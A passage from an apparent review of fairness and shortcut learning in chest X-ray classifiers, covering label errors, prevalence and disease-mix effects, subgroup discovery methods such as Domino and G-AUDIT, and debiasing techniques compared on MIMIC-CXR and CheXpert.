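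Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, tested whether networks learn such a bias. They changed the labels of a random 25% of the ill patients in one group to "healthy", trained ten classifiers on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them against the original labels. On MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the mislabelled group was either women, patients aged 60 or over, or non-White patients. The team also used skin and eye images.

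The damage depended on how well a network could recognise the group. Where the AUROC for recognising it was below 0.9, as with sex in eye images, accuracy did not fall significantly. On chest X-rays it was always above 0.9 (0.93 for age, 0.95 for race and 0.99 for sex on MIMIC-CXR), and accuracy fell mostly in the mislabelled group. The reason follows from splitting the prediction by group *a*:

P(label | image) = Σₐ P(label | image, *a*) × P(*a* | image)

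If the image reveals the group, one of the weights P(*a* | image) is close to 1, and the classifier applies that group's rule, including its labelling errors. Otherwise, the classifier applies the same blend of rules to everyone, so the errors affect all groups a little and a comparison between groups won't show them.

If Boston radiologists systematically overlooked disease in one group, a classifier trained on MIMIC-CXR would therefore probably learn to miss it too. The experiment can't show whether they did, and its 25% is likely higher than the bias already in the data.

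### Prevalence alone or a different mix of disease?

Bernhardt and colleagues attribute jointly shifted error rates to population and prevalence shift, but prevalence by itself can't cause them. The underdiagnosis rate in a group is an average over the kinds of disease *k* that its ill patients have:

P(cleared | ill, group) = Σₖ P(cleared | *k*) × P(*k* | ill, group)

This assumes that the classifier treats the same disease alike in every group. The formula doesn't include the share of the group that is ill. If twice as many people in the group were ill, with the same mix of disease, the classifier would wrongly clear twice as many people but the same percentage of the ill.

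The mix of mild and severe disease in a group affects its underdiagnosis rate. Suppose a classifier labels 30% of patients with mild disease and 5% of those with severe disease as healthy, in every group. In a group where 60% of ill patients have mild disease, the underdiagnosis rate is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%. In a group where 30% of ill patients have mild disease, it is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 5% = 12.5%. The rates differ by 7.5 percentage points even though the classifier is equally likely to miss disease of the same severity in either group.

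Such a difference can itself come from unequal care. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a group whose members are diagnosed later, so the same condition looks more severe on their X-rays. The classifier would then miss fewer of these patients, and their low underdiagnosis rate would be a sign that the health system had let their disease progress.

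Milder disease in a group would explain why the classifier in the 2021 study missed disease more often in that group, but not why it raised fewer false alarms about the group's healthy patients. If the classifier treated individual patients the same way regardless of group, those healthy patients must also have looked healthier on X-ray than healthy patients in other groups. This could happen in a younger group, where ill patients might have milder disease and healthy patients might have fewer harmless changes.

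Prevalence can still affect the error rates if the classifier infers the group from the image. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) work out when the best possible classifier has equal true and false positive rates across groups. If only prevalence differs, the rates are equal as long as the classifier doesn't use group membership. If it does, or if the disease looks different in different groups, the rates may differ.

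Age in MIMIC-CXR shows how large this effect could be, because "no finding" is far more common among the young. If the lungs in an image look equally typical of ill and healthy people, a classifier that detects the patient's age and accounts for how common the label is at that age will give "no finding" a score of 0.63 for a patient aged 18 to 40 and 0.23 for one over 80. At a threshold of 0.5, it labels only the younger patient "no finding". Both scores are calibrated, but they lead to more missed disease among the young and more false alarms among the old.

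Prevalence can explain a gap in this way only if the classifier uses age or race, or a proxy for them. So this explanation describes how a shortcut would work rather than ruling one out.

### Matching patients by age and disease

Glocker and colleagues measured how much of the racial gap remains when the groups are more alike. They trained a DenseNet-121 on MIMIC-CXR and set each threshold so that the false positive rate was 20% across all test patients. They then resampled the test set with replacement so that the racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and disease prevalence. They kept the classifier and its thresholds the same.

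| Error rate on MIMIC-CXR (%) | White, original | Black, original | White, matched | Black, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients wrongly cleared | 19 | 25 | 20 | 21 |
| Healthy patients not cleared | 25 | 20 | 26 | 23 |
| Effusions missed | 16 | 21 | 15 | 20 |
| False alarms for effusion | 22 | 15 | 22 | 16 |

Matching reduced the underdiagnosis gap from 6 points to 1 and the overdiagnosis gap from 5 points to 3. On CheXpert, Black patients' underdiagnosis rate fell from 23% to 20%, the same as for White and Asian patients. Most of the racial gap in "no finding" errors is therefore associated with differences in age and disease.

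Age probably explains less than half of the 6 points. Black patients in the MIMIC-CXR sample are on average five years younger than White patients. Yang and colleagues found that underdiagnosis differed by about 20 points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. That is very roughly 0.4 points per year, so five years would account for about 2 points, though their figure comes from a different model. The mix of disease could explain some of the rest. Among images without a "no finding" label, Glocker and colleagues counted an effusion in 38% of White patients' but only 27% of Black patients'. Classifiers seldom label an image with an effusion "no finding", so this difference is a real counterpart to the mild and severe example, and matching on prevalence probably evened it out. Differences in age and in the type and size of the abnormality contribute to poorer performance in some racial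 groups across MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a collection from Emory University, so the pattern isn't specific to one hospital.

Matching shows which differences between patients accompany a gap, but a gap of 1 point after matching doesn't mean that patients are safe from the unmatched gap. The Black patients in the hospital are still younger, and the classifier still wrongly classifies 25% of the ill ones as healthy. If it does so because it uses youth as a sign of health, matching on age removes the effect from the racial comparison but leaves the shortcut in place. Matching also doesn't correct wrong labels in the data.

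Matching hardly changed the gaps for effusion. The classifier's miss rate was still 5 points higher for Black patients, and its false alarm rate was 6 points lower. Glocker and colleagues conclude that their models are worse at detecting effusion in Black patients. The CheXpert results support this, with an AUROC after matching of 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients. On MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC was slightly higher for Black patients (0.90 against 0.89), so the problem there is a shift in scores at a shared threshold. The classifier may be using race, or Black patients' effusions may be smaller, a difference that matching on age and prevalence wouldn't remove.

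Glocker and colleagues also trained a classifier on CheXpert and tested it on MIMIC-CXR. It wrongly cleared 25% of ill Black patients and 19% of ill White patients, the same rates as the classifier trained on MIMIC-CXR. They take this as a sign that the gap comes from the composition of the test set. The odds of a "no finding" label are about 1.6 times as high for Black as for White patients in the MIMIC-CXR training images, but only 1.2 times as high in CheXpert. If the classifiers had learned this link between race and label and it caused the gap, the one trained on CheXpert should have had a smaller gap. The equal gaps are fairly good evidence against this link as the main cause, but not against a shortcut based on age, which a classifier could learn from either dataset.

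All these comparisons cover only patients whose race was recorded. Pfohl and colleagues show that when entry into a dataset depends on both the disease and the group, even the best classifier for that dataset may be calibrated differently across groups in the wider population. The gap among patients without a recorded race could therefore be larger or smaller than the measured one.

### How often the labels are wrong in each group

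Zhang and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the 2021 study, had a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the labelling program had marked "no finding", about 200 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. The label was correct for 64.1% of them. The error rates the MIMIC-CXR team had measured imply about 87%, so the radiologists may have disagreed about what counts as a finding.

The accuracy of the labels did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity. But the check had only about 400 reports per ethnic group, so it could easily have missed a 5-point difference, which is nearly as large as the racial gap in underdiagnosis. Accuracy did differ by age, and was highest for patients aged 18 to 40 and lowest for those over 80.

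Prevalence alone would cause some difference of this kind, because few old patients are free of findings and a label's precision falls when it is rarely true. But labelling programs also seem to make more errors on old patients' reports. AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays* describes a comparison of four labelling tools, including the CheXpert program and ChatGPT-4, on 692 MIMIC-CXR cases and 3,665 from Indiana. Compared with labels from three radiologists, the tools made the most errors for patients over 80, with an average error rate of 15.8%.

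When an old patient is ill but has a "no finding" label, a classifier that correctly flags them as ill gets marked wrong. Label errors can therefore inflate the measured overdiagnosis of old patients and lower their AUROC, as Zhang and colleagues suspect. The errors they found don't explain why classifiers wrongly clear so many young patients, since the young had the most accurate labels. A full answer would also require checking the disease labels, because a healthy young patient with a false disease label would count as underdiagnosed when the classifier correctly cleared them.

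The reviewing radiologist saw only the reports, so the check could not reveal disease that the original radiologist had missed in the image. To look for signs of such missed disease, Zhang and colleagues compared the classifier's scores with deaths in hospital and length of stay. If radiologists missed more disease in Black patients, one might expect Black patients to die more often than White patients with the same "no finding" score. The researchers found no such difference, though patients recorded as "other" ethnicity did die more often than their scores would suggest. The result for Black patients is weak reassurance, because few missed findings are fatal and deaths depend on many other factors. No one has directly tested on MIMIC-CXR the suspicion that the classifiers copy doctors' own underdiagnosis.

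### Does breast tissue explain the gap between women and men?

If classifiers perform differently on women and men because breast tissue casts a haze over the lungs, the cause is anatomical, and changing the labels or the patient mix will not remove the gap. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*. They trained networks on data with no women, half women or only women, using one image per patient, and repeated each experiment on ten different splits.

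For pneumothorax on ChestX-ray14, the AUROC was higher for men even when the network had trained only on women, but on CheXpert it was higher for women. If a physical difference between the sexes caused the gap, it should favour the same sex in both datasets.

The researchers then cut off the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts. Performance dropped slightly for both sexes, and the gap remained. Cropping also removes the lower lungs, where effusions collect, so it is a rough test for some diseases. It suits pneumothorax better because trapped air often rises to the top of the chest.

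The team also trained pneumothorax classifiers on each dataset and tested them on both. A large gap between the sexes appeared only on ChestX-ray14 test images, whichever dataset the network had trained on. The cause is therefore probably in those images or their labels. Chest drains are one possible explanation. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) finds that, on both datasets, pneumothorax scores are lower without a drain, and male and female patients may differ in how often they have one.

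Label errors could also explain the gaps. Some patients in these datasets have dozens of images, and Weng and colleagues point to evidence that the labelling program can mistake a report of "no change from previous" for "no finding". Performance was considerably higher when they chose an image with the disease for every patient who had one than when they chose images at random. They interpret this as evidence that some "no finding" labels are wrong. Choosing images this way may also have made the task easier, because the comparison patients then had no recorded instance of the disease.

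None of these experiments used MIMIC-CXR. In Glocker and colleagues' test on that dataset, the classifier wrongly cleared 21% of ill women and 19% of ill men, a small gap. Breast tissue could still contribute to that gap, but it is unlikely to be the main cause, given the results from the other datasets.

### Which remedy fits which cause

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, keep prevalence and annotation as causes from the 2022 response and add presentation, meaning the same disease looks different in different groups. Each cause can be legitimate or unfair, and the data alone often can't show which. As a rule of thumb, they imagine an unbiased hospital and ask whether the difference would still exist there. A higher risk of disease in old age would still exist, but a labelling habit that overlooks disease in one group should not.

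| Cause of a gap | Best evidence so far | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Different ages or mix of disease | Matching removes most of the Black–White gap in "no finding" on MIMIC-CXR | Compare similar patients to find the cause, then improve detection of the disease the classifier misses |
| Classifier infers the group and its prevalence | Likely for age, possible for race and effusion | Keep it if the score should express risk and the difference will persist; otherwise rebalance the training data or discourage use of the attribute |
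| Disease looks different | Possible for effusion in Black patients, little direct evidence | Better images or more examples; standard training if the difference is biological |
| Wrong labels | Strong for patients over 80 on MIMIC-CXR | Relabel both training and test images |

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, define the fairest model as the one that would perform best if all unfair influences were removed from the data. This is a sensible aim, but it makes fairness depend on a judgement about causes that cannot be made from error rates alone.

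The wrong remedy can make a classifier worse. A separate threshold for Black patients could equalise the share of missed effusions in the table, whatever caused the gap. If their effusions really are smaller, the threshold would catch more of them but also cause more false alarms. If the labels are wrong, it would fit the classifier more closely to the wrong labels, and results on the same test set would appear to improve.

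## How can failing subgroups be found when no one has labelled them?

Measuring an error rate for women, or for patients over 80, requires a record of each patient's sex or age. A classifier can also fail on a group that nobody has labelled, such as pneumothorax cases without a drain, while its average performance stays high. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call this hidden stratification. They give the example of the label "lung cancer", which covers tumours that look quite different.

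Hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital show how little such a group can affect the average. A network detected 98.1% of 643 fractures. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by type, which showed that the network had detected only 90% of the 38 subtle ones. These made up 6% of all the fractures but about a third of those the network missed.

Sorting helps only if someone thinks of the right types beforehand. Another option is to look through the classifier's errors. A radiologist who did this for ChestX-ray14 noticed that many missed pneumothorax cases had no drain. But this takes an expert's time and depends on what the expert happens to notice, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to automate the search by using the classifier's features to split the pneumothorax images into clusters. Drains were visible in 17% of images in a cluster with many errors and 84% in one with few.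 The same procedure revealed little on MURA, a set of bone X-rays, where metal hardware was about equally common in the two clusters (29% and 26%).

### From images to candidate groups

Later methods for subgroup discovery mostly follow the same steps:

1. Run each image through a network to get its features. This can be the classifier itself or a separate model, such as CLIP.
2. Compress the features, often to 128 numbers per image.
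3. Cluster the images, usually with a Gaussian mixture model. This treats each group as a bell-shaped cloud of points and estimates its centre and spread. Some methods also use the classifier's predictions and the disease labels here.
4. Measure the errors in each group and pick out the worst ones.
5. Describe those groups by looking at the images or by checking which recorded attributes are unusually common in them.

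Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a widely used version. Their model assigns an image to group *j* with a probability proportional to

P(*j*) × P(features | *j*) × P(label | *j*)^γ × P(prediction | *j*)^γ

The weight γ sets how much the label and the prediction count relative to the features when images are grouped. At γ = 0, the grouping depends only on the image's appearance. A high γ tends to produce groups with a single type of error, such as false alarms.

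The team tested Domino on 1,235 problems with a known failing group, which they built from photographs, brain-wave recordings and MIMIC-CXR images. The failing group was rare in the training data in some problems, had many wrong labels in others, and contradicted a correlation that the classifier could exploit in the rest. Domino identified 36% of the failing groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has no hidden failures.

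The best source of features depends on the kind of failure. On MIMIC-CXR, the classifier's own features worked worst for rare and mislabelled groups but were competitive for groups that contradicted a correlation, presumably because a classifier must encode a cue to rely on it.

### From a gap between men and women to chest drains

Pneumothorax classifiers do better on men in ChestX-ray14 and on women in CheXpert, a gap that Weng and colleagues left unexplained. *Slicing Through Bias* applied subgroup discovery to this gap.

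*Slicing Through Bias* used the features of the classifier under study and clustered images with and without pneumothorax separately. It ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the true label (1 or 0). Among images with pneumothorax, the worst cluster had fewer drains than average. Among CheXpert images without pneumothorax, the worst cluster had more, as one would expect if drains raise the score. (The paper's text states the opposite for both, but its own account of the shortcut requires this direction.)

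The lower scores for images without a drain are better supported, because they appeared in both sexes and in patients with and without a pneumothorax.

Men and women also differed in how often a drain was visible:

| Share of images with a drain (%) | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14, pneumothorax | 49.5 | 42.8 |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.5 | 50.2 |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 23.0 | 14.7 |

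These differences could explain why the gap changes direction. In ChestX-ray14, men with a pneumothorax are more likely than women with one to have a drain, which helps the classifier detect the condition. Among CheXpert patients without a pneumothorax, drains are more common in men, which can lead to false positives. Ranking the CheXpert images only by whether a drain is present would give an AUROC of about 0.68 for women and 0.64 for men.

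The follow-up test used CheXpert. With the original distribution of drains, the AUROC differed significantly between the sexes (p < 0.001). Once the team equalised the share of images with drains, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). This is good evidence that drains cause much of the gap on CheXpert, though a non-significant result doesn't rule out a remaining difference.

The explanation is less certain for ChestX-ray14 because its drain labels are questionable. The radiologist in the 2019 study found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set, far more than either figure in the table. The 7-point difference between the sexes is small compared with that gap.

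For atelectasis, the same method pointed to the wires of heart monitors (ECG wires). The researchers, who are not radiologists, checked 100 random images from each of four clusters:

| Images with ECG wires (%) | Best cluster | Worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 99 | 50 |
| No atelectasis | 10 | 95 |

In both rows, wires were more common in the cluster where the classifier gave higher scores. The classifier may be using wires as a shortcut, but the same pattern would appear if it responded to something else that accompanies wires, such as bedside imaging. The team did not repeat the balancing test for wires, so the role of wires in the gap between men and women remains a hypothesis.

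### Fifteen groups of heart images

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, ran a larger search on CheXpert Plus, a version of CheXpert with more patient and image data. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect an enlarged heart, splitting 223,228 images into training, validation and test sets. They then clustered the images with a simplified form of Domino that uses CLIP features and the classifier's predictions. This form needs no disease labels, so it can also run on new, unlabelled images.

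The search produced 15 groups, with 223 to 4,354 test images each. The true positive rate, or sensitivity, ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across them. Across 17 groups defined by recorded attributes such as sex, age, race and projection, it ranged only from 0.39 to 0.60. Some of the discovered groups were:

| Group | What sets it apart | True positive rate | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
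| All test images | | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| A5 | High scores from the classifier | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| A10 | High scores, PA projection, pacemakers, Pacific Islanders | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| A0 | Men with a high body mass index | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| A4 | Support devices, otherwise unexplained | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| A14 | Support devices, otherwise unexplained | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| A6 | Unexplained | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.82 |

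View, projection and support devices distinguished the groups most clearly, and sex was mildly associated with five of them. These patterns partly reflect the choice of CLIP, which learned from everyday images. With BiomedCLIP, which learned from biomedical images and text, the performance gaps were similar, but four groups were associated with lung disease and one with old age.

In A10, the pacemaker group, the classifier seems to be using pacemakers as a shortcut. Pacemakers are associated with heart disease, and Sourget and colleagues had already found that they raised the score for an enlarged heart on PadChest. The classifier's false-positive rate in A10 was four times the rate in the whole test set, but its AUROC was about the same. Both results would be expected if the classifier raised every score in the group by a similar amount.

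To test this idea, Bissoto and colleagues retrained the classifier to do better on A10. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on ill and healthy patients) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on 200 test images with pacemaker labels. With so few images, the improvement may well be due to chance. The original classifier also scored 70% on the whole test set, so by this measure it wasn't doing unusually badly on pacemaker images.

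Other groups had no satisfactory explanation. A6 was not strongly associated with any recorded attribute. A4 and A14 both contained many support devices, but their true positive rates differed by 24 points. The estimate for A4 has a margin of error of 18 points. An expert might find a common feature by looking at the images, but there may not be one.

### How much of the gap does the clustering create?

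A way of splitting the images can produce large gaps in true and false positive rates without identifying any kind of patient on whom the classifier fails. In the earlier invented example, a classifier marked 240 of 1,000 images as showing an effusion. If someone groups the images only by the classifier's answer, both rates are 100% among the 240 positives and 0% among the other 760, which is the largest gap possible.

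A5 is close to this extreme. The classifier marked about 98% of A5's images as showing an enlarged heart, and 61% of the group had one, so about 61% of the positive answers were correct. The published rates imply a figure of roughly 58% across the whole test set, so a positive answer was about as reliable in A5 as in the test set overall.

Bissoto and colleagues argue that differences in prevalence can't explain all the gaps, because gaps also appear in the true positive rate and the AUROC. They are right about prevalence, but selecting images by score changes both measures. Suppose the scores of ill and healthy patients follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.86. Among the images above a threshold that 6% of healthy patients exceed, the AUROC is only about 0.69, because the selection removes the low-scoring healthy patients, who are easiest to tell from ill ones. The AUROC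 in group A5 was 0.67, and no other group's AUROC differed significantly.

The low true positive rates have a similar explanation. If clustering puts most of the classifier's positive predictions into a few groups, the classifier will appear to miss most of the disease in the others. In A14 it missed 85% of the enlarged hearts. But the published rates imply that only about 7% of the A14 patients it classified as negative had an enlarged heart, compared with about 9% across the test set.

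*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, an earlier paper by the same team (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), shows that raising γ widens the accuracy gap between groups and eventually makes the groups less coherent. The team chose γ = 10 for CheXpert Plus, just below the point where coherence fell sharply. At that setting, if a prediction is twice as common in one group as in another, it multiplies an image's odds of belonging to the first group by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. This is sensible for finding candidate subgroups, but it makes the gap a poor measure of how unequally the classifier performs across patients.

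The method can still find real failures. In a separate test, the researchers added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to CheXpert Plus images. Each mark appeared on 80% of the images with an enlarged heart and 20% of the others. Without any information about the marks, the search separated all four combinations, and the accuracies in the clearest groups matched the true accuracies. But the marks were conspicuous and strongly correlated with the label, so the test provides little evidence about subtler causes.

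One way to avoid the circularity is to group X-rays without using the classifier's predictions. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) grouped X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail, which reflects properties such as sharpness and noise. They trained classifiers on CheXpert and tested them on a mixture of CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest. For comparison, they made random groups with the same sizes and mix of labels.

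The AUROC varied more between the discovered groups than between the random ones, sometimes nearly twice as much. Some of the variation was therefore real, but chance alone produced more than half as much. The discovered groups may also partly separate the four datasets, and a classifier trained on CheXpert would probably do better on some datasets than on others.

### Describing a group correctly

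Even when a group has a real excess of errors, its description can be wrong, and A0 may be an example. Bissoto and colleagues describe A0 as men with a high body mass index and suggest that such patients could go to a doctor for manual assessment. Yet in their table, the true positive rate was 0.48 for men and 0.47 for patients with a body mass index over 40, about the same as for all patients. The classifier could still do worse on men with a high body mass index, but A0 may just contain the ones whose enlarged hearts it missed.

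In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often people draw wrong conclusions from such groups. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of everyday photographs on which a network had made many errors, and described where they thought the network failed. The researchers then looked for other photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 points lower than usual.

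By this standard, 73% of descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for another method, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random collections of errors. The number of photographs in a group that fitted the description was almost unrelated to whether the description was correct. A tool that looks for errors can pick out the misclassified images from a coherent category and omit the correctly classified ones.

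The remedy is to test a discovered group's description on all images that fit it, including those outside the group. *Slicing Through Bias* did something close to this for drains, so its conclusion about them doesn't depend on how it formed the clusters.

*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the naming problem by predicting missing attributes from the image, including sex, age group and view on CheXpert. The method calibrates its predictions on a small set of images with real records, and keeps them as probabilities so that uncertain cases don't count as certain. The resulting groups are easy to understand, but the method can't discover an attribute that nobody thought to include.

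### Screening a dataset before training

Developers can also look for exploitable cues before they train a classifier. In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reported on G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe how it works. For each recorded attribute, the tool measures two things:

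- Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the disease label. The measure is mutual information, H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*), where H is uncertainty, *Y* the label and *A* the attribute, with an adjustment for chance.
- Detectability is how well a network can recognise the attribute from the image. The tool trains the network on part of the data, predicts the attribute for the rest, and repeats this until every image has a prediction. It then computes the mutual information between the predicted and true values.

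An attribute is a likely shortcut if it scores high on both. In the drain example with 75% and 25%, knowing whether there is a drain reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis from 1 bit to 0.81 bits, so the utility is about 0.19 before the adjustment.

To measure detectability, the tool trains separate networks on images with and without the disease, because the disease itself affects the X-ray. A network trained on both could seem to detect drains when it actually detects pneumothorax and predicts a drain from that.

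The researchers tested G-AUDIT on skin photographs, doctors' notes and intensive care records, but not on chest X-rays. Among 25,331 skin images, the year and the original image height and width carried the highest risk, ahead of age, sex and skin colour. The network could still predict the original dimensions after the images had been resized, probably because those dimensions indicated which camera or clinic the image came from.

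To estimate the possible damage, the team added an artificial mark with a chosen utility, trained a classifier, and tested it on images where the mark indicated the wrong answer. When the mark's utility matched that of the riskiest skin attributes, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This drop is roughly the worst case, because real cues are harder to detect and rarely reverse completely.

Drenkow and colleagues' procedure could detect chest drains only after someone had labelled them, although they write that it would do so automatically. On MIMIC-CXR it could screen projection, age and sex, but not drains. A high score also does not prove that a classifier will use an attribute or that using it would be wrong, so the researchers leave that judgement to medical experts. Subgroup discovery could suggest unlabelled attributes to check. The suspicion about ECG wires, for instance, came from looking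 at clusters, and checking it took labels for only 400 images.

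## Can shortcuts be trained or calibrated away?

A developer who knows what the shortcut is, and which images contain it, can remove most of its effect. Simple methods do this about as well as elaborate ones. Methods for reducing the gaps between patient groups on MIMIC-CXR work much less well. The main comparison found none that beat ordinary training on balanced data, and some made the classifier worse for everyone.

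The remedies differ in what they change and in the labels they require:

| Remedy | What it changes | Shortcut or group labels required |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | How often each kind of image appears in training | For the training images |
| GroupDRO | How much each group's errors count | For the training images |
| Just Train Twice | How much an earlier model's errors count | None for training, some for tuning |
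| Adversarial training, disentanglement | What information the features contain | For the training images |
| Last-layer retraining | The weights of the final layer | For a small held-out set |
| Recalibration by group | The finished scores | For a validation set and for every new patient |
| Cropping, masking, augmentation | The image | None |

### Changing which errors count

In the earlier example of 1,000 training images, a classifier that could use only the drain did best by scoring images with a drain 0.75 and those without 0.25. Its penalty was 0.29 on each aligned case and 1.39 on each misaligned one. Standard training favoured relying on the drain because aligned cases outnumbered misaligned ones three to one.

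Resampling repeats the misaligned images until all four combinations of drain and disease are equally common. The same scores then give an average loss of (0.29 + 1.39)/2 = 0.84, which is higher than the 0.69 from scoring every image 0.5, so ignoring the drain becomes the better choice.

Balancing the training data removes the correlation only if it makes disease equally common in images with and without a drain. The example already has 500 images of each kind, so equalising those numbers would change nothing. Zhang and colleagues tested balanced training on MIMIC-CXR with patient groups of equal size, but the groups could still differ in how often they had each label. Lotfinia and colleagues also balanced only the number of images per racial group, which may be one reason balancing didn't narrow their gaps.

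GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) leaves the images alone and replaces the average penalty with the penalty of the worst-off group:

θ* = argmin over θ of max over *g* of L_*g*(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and L_*g* for the average penalty in group *g*. After each batch of images, the algorithm counts errors more heavily in the groups with the highest penalties. If the groups are the four combinations of drain and disease, the drain rule has a worst-group penalty of 1.39, compared with 0.69 for a rule that ignores the drain. But a group can also have a high penalty because its images are hard to read or its labels are wrong, and extra weight on its errors won't fix either problem. Both problems probably affect patients over 80 in MIMIC-CXR.

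Just Train Twice does not need group labels. It trains an ordinary classifier, then trains a second one with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. If the first classifier relied on a shortcut, many of those images will be cases where the shortcut predicts the wrong label.

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert for "no finding", pneumothorax and fracture, with groups defined by race, sex and age. None did better than balanced training for the worst-off group on any measure. Balanced training sometimes improved on standard training, mostly in AUROC. Just Train Twice and another method that needs no group labels gave less accurate and less well calibrated classifiers. Mislabelled images, which are common for "no finding", may be part of the reason. When a classifier is right about a mislabelled image, it is counted as wrong, and the second round of training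 then pushes it towards the false label.

### Removing the cue from the features

Adversarial training tries to make the shortcut invisible to the final layer. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) has an extra layer, the adversary, that learns to predict the group from the features. The backbone learns to help the disease layer and to frustrate the adversary, by minimising

L = L_disease − λ L_group

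where L_group is the adversary's penalty and λ sets how much it matters. In practice, a component between the adversary and the backbone reverses the sign of the training signal, so that whatever would help the adversary makes the backbone do the opposite.

This objective penalises accurate detection when disease is more common in one group. In MIMIC-CXR, effusion is more common in images of White patients than in those of Black patients, so even a perfect effusion detector would reveal a little about race, and a DANN would penalise it. The conditional version, CDANN, compares groups only among patients with the same label, so it does not penalise detecting the disease.

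Disentanglement methods split the features into one part for the disease and another for the cue, then penalise any dependence between the two. They differ mainly in how they measure that dependence. Some use mutual information, which is how much one part reveals about the other. Others use distance correlation, which is zero only if the parts are independent.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* compares several of these methods on CheXpert, with effusion as the disease and sex as the shortcut. In 95% of the training images, patients with effusion were of one sex and patients without it were of the other. One test set had no such correlation, and another reversed it.

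| Method | AUROC, no correlation | AUROC, reversed | Sex recognised from the disease features | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |
| Resampling | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Resampling and adversarial | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% | 8 |
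| Resampling and distance correlation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |

The paper recommends combining resampling with disentanglement. The combination helped on its eye scans, but on CheXpert it beat resampling alone by only 0.01, while results varied by about 0.04 between training runs. Resampling also left a fair amount of information about sex in the disease features, so sex could still be recognised from them more often than the 50% expected from guessing. This did little apparent harm to the diagnosis, which is further evidence that a model can encode an attribute without using it.

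A 95% correlation is much stronger than the natural link between sex and effusion in CheXpert. When the team weakened the correlation to 70–85%, several methods still helped on the reversed test set, by varying amounts. The network was also small and compressed each image into four numbers, so the methods may rank differently with a larger classifier.

Real datasets have several shortcuts at once. Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025), in *MIMM-X*, extended the mutual information method to handle this. They trained a DenseNet-121 to detect effusion in 4,126 CheXpert images, in which effusion was strongly correlated with both sex and age. The percentages of correct answers were:

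| Method | Same correlations as in training | Both correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 82.6 | 42.6 |
| Distance correlation | 87.8 | 42.2 |
| Mutual information, one shortcut only | 87.2 | 51.0 |
| Resampling | 77.7 | 70.3 |
| MIMM-X | 86.3 | 70.4 |

A classifier corrected for only sex or only age can still use the other, which explains why the version corrected for a single shortcut did little better than chance on the reversed test.

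MIMM-X beat resampling on that test by about 3 images out of 2,692. Fay and colleagues suggest judging a method by how little its accuracy falls when the correlations reverse. Resampling did better by this standard, losing 7 points while MIMM-X lost 16. MIMM-X was more accurate when the correlations held, but its larger drop suggests that some of this advantage came from the shortcuts. MIMM-X has the practical advantage of not enlarging the training set. Resampling repeated enough images to more than triple the set in the team's brain scan experiment. Both methods require the developer to name the shortcuts in advance.

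### Correcting the last layer or the scores

The methods discussed so far retrain the whole network. Hospitals increasingly use foundation models whose backbones they can't or don't want to change, so some remedies correct only what comes after the backbone. These remedies assume that the backbone's features already contain the signs of disease and that the final layer gives the shortcut too much weight.

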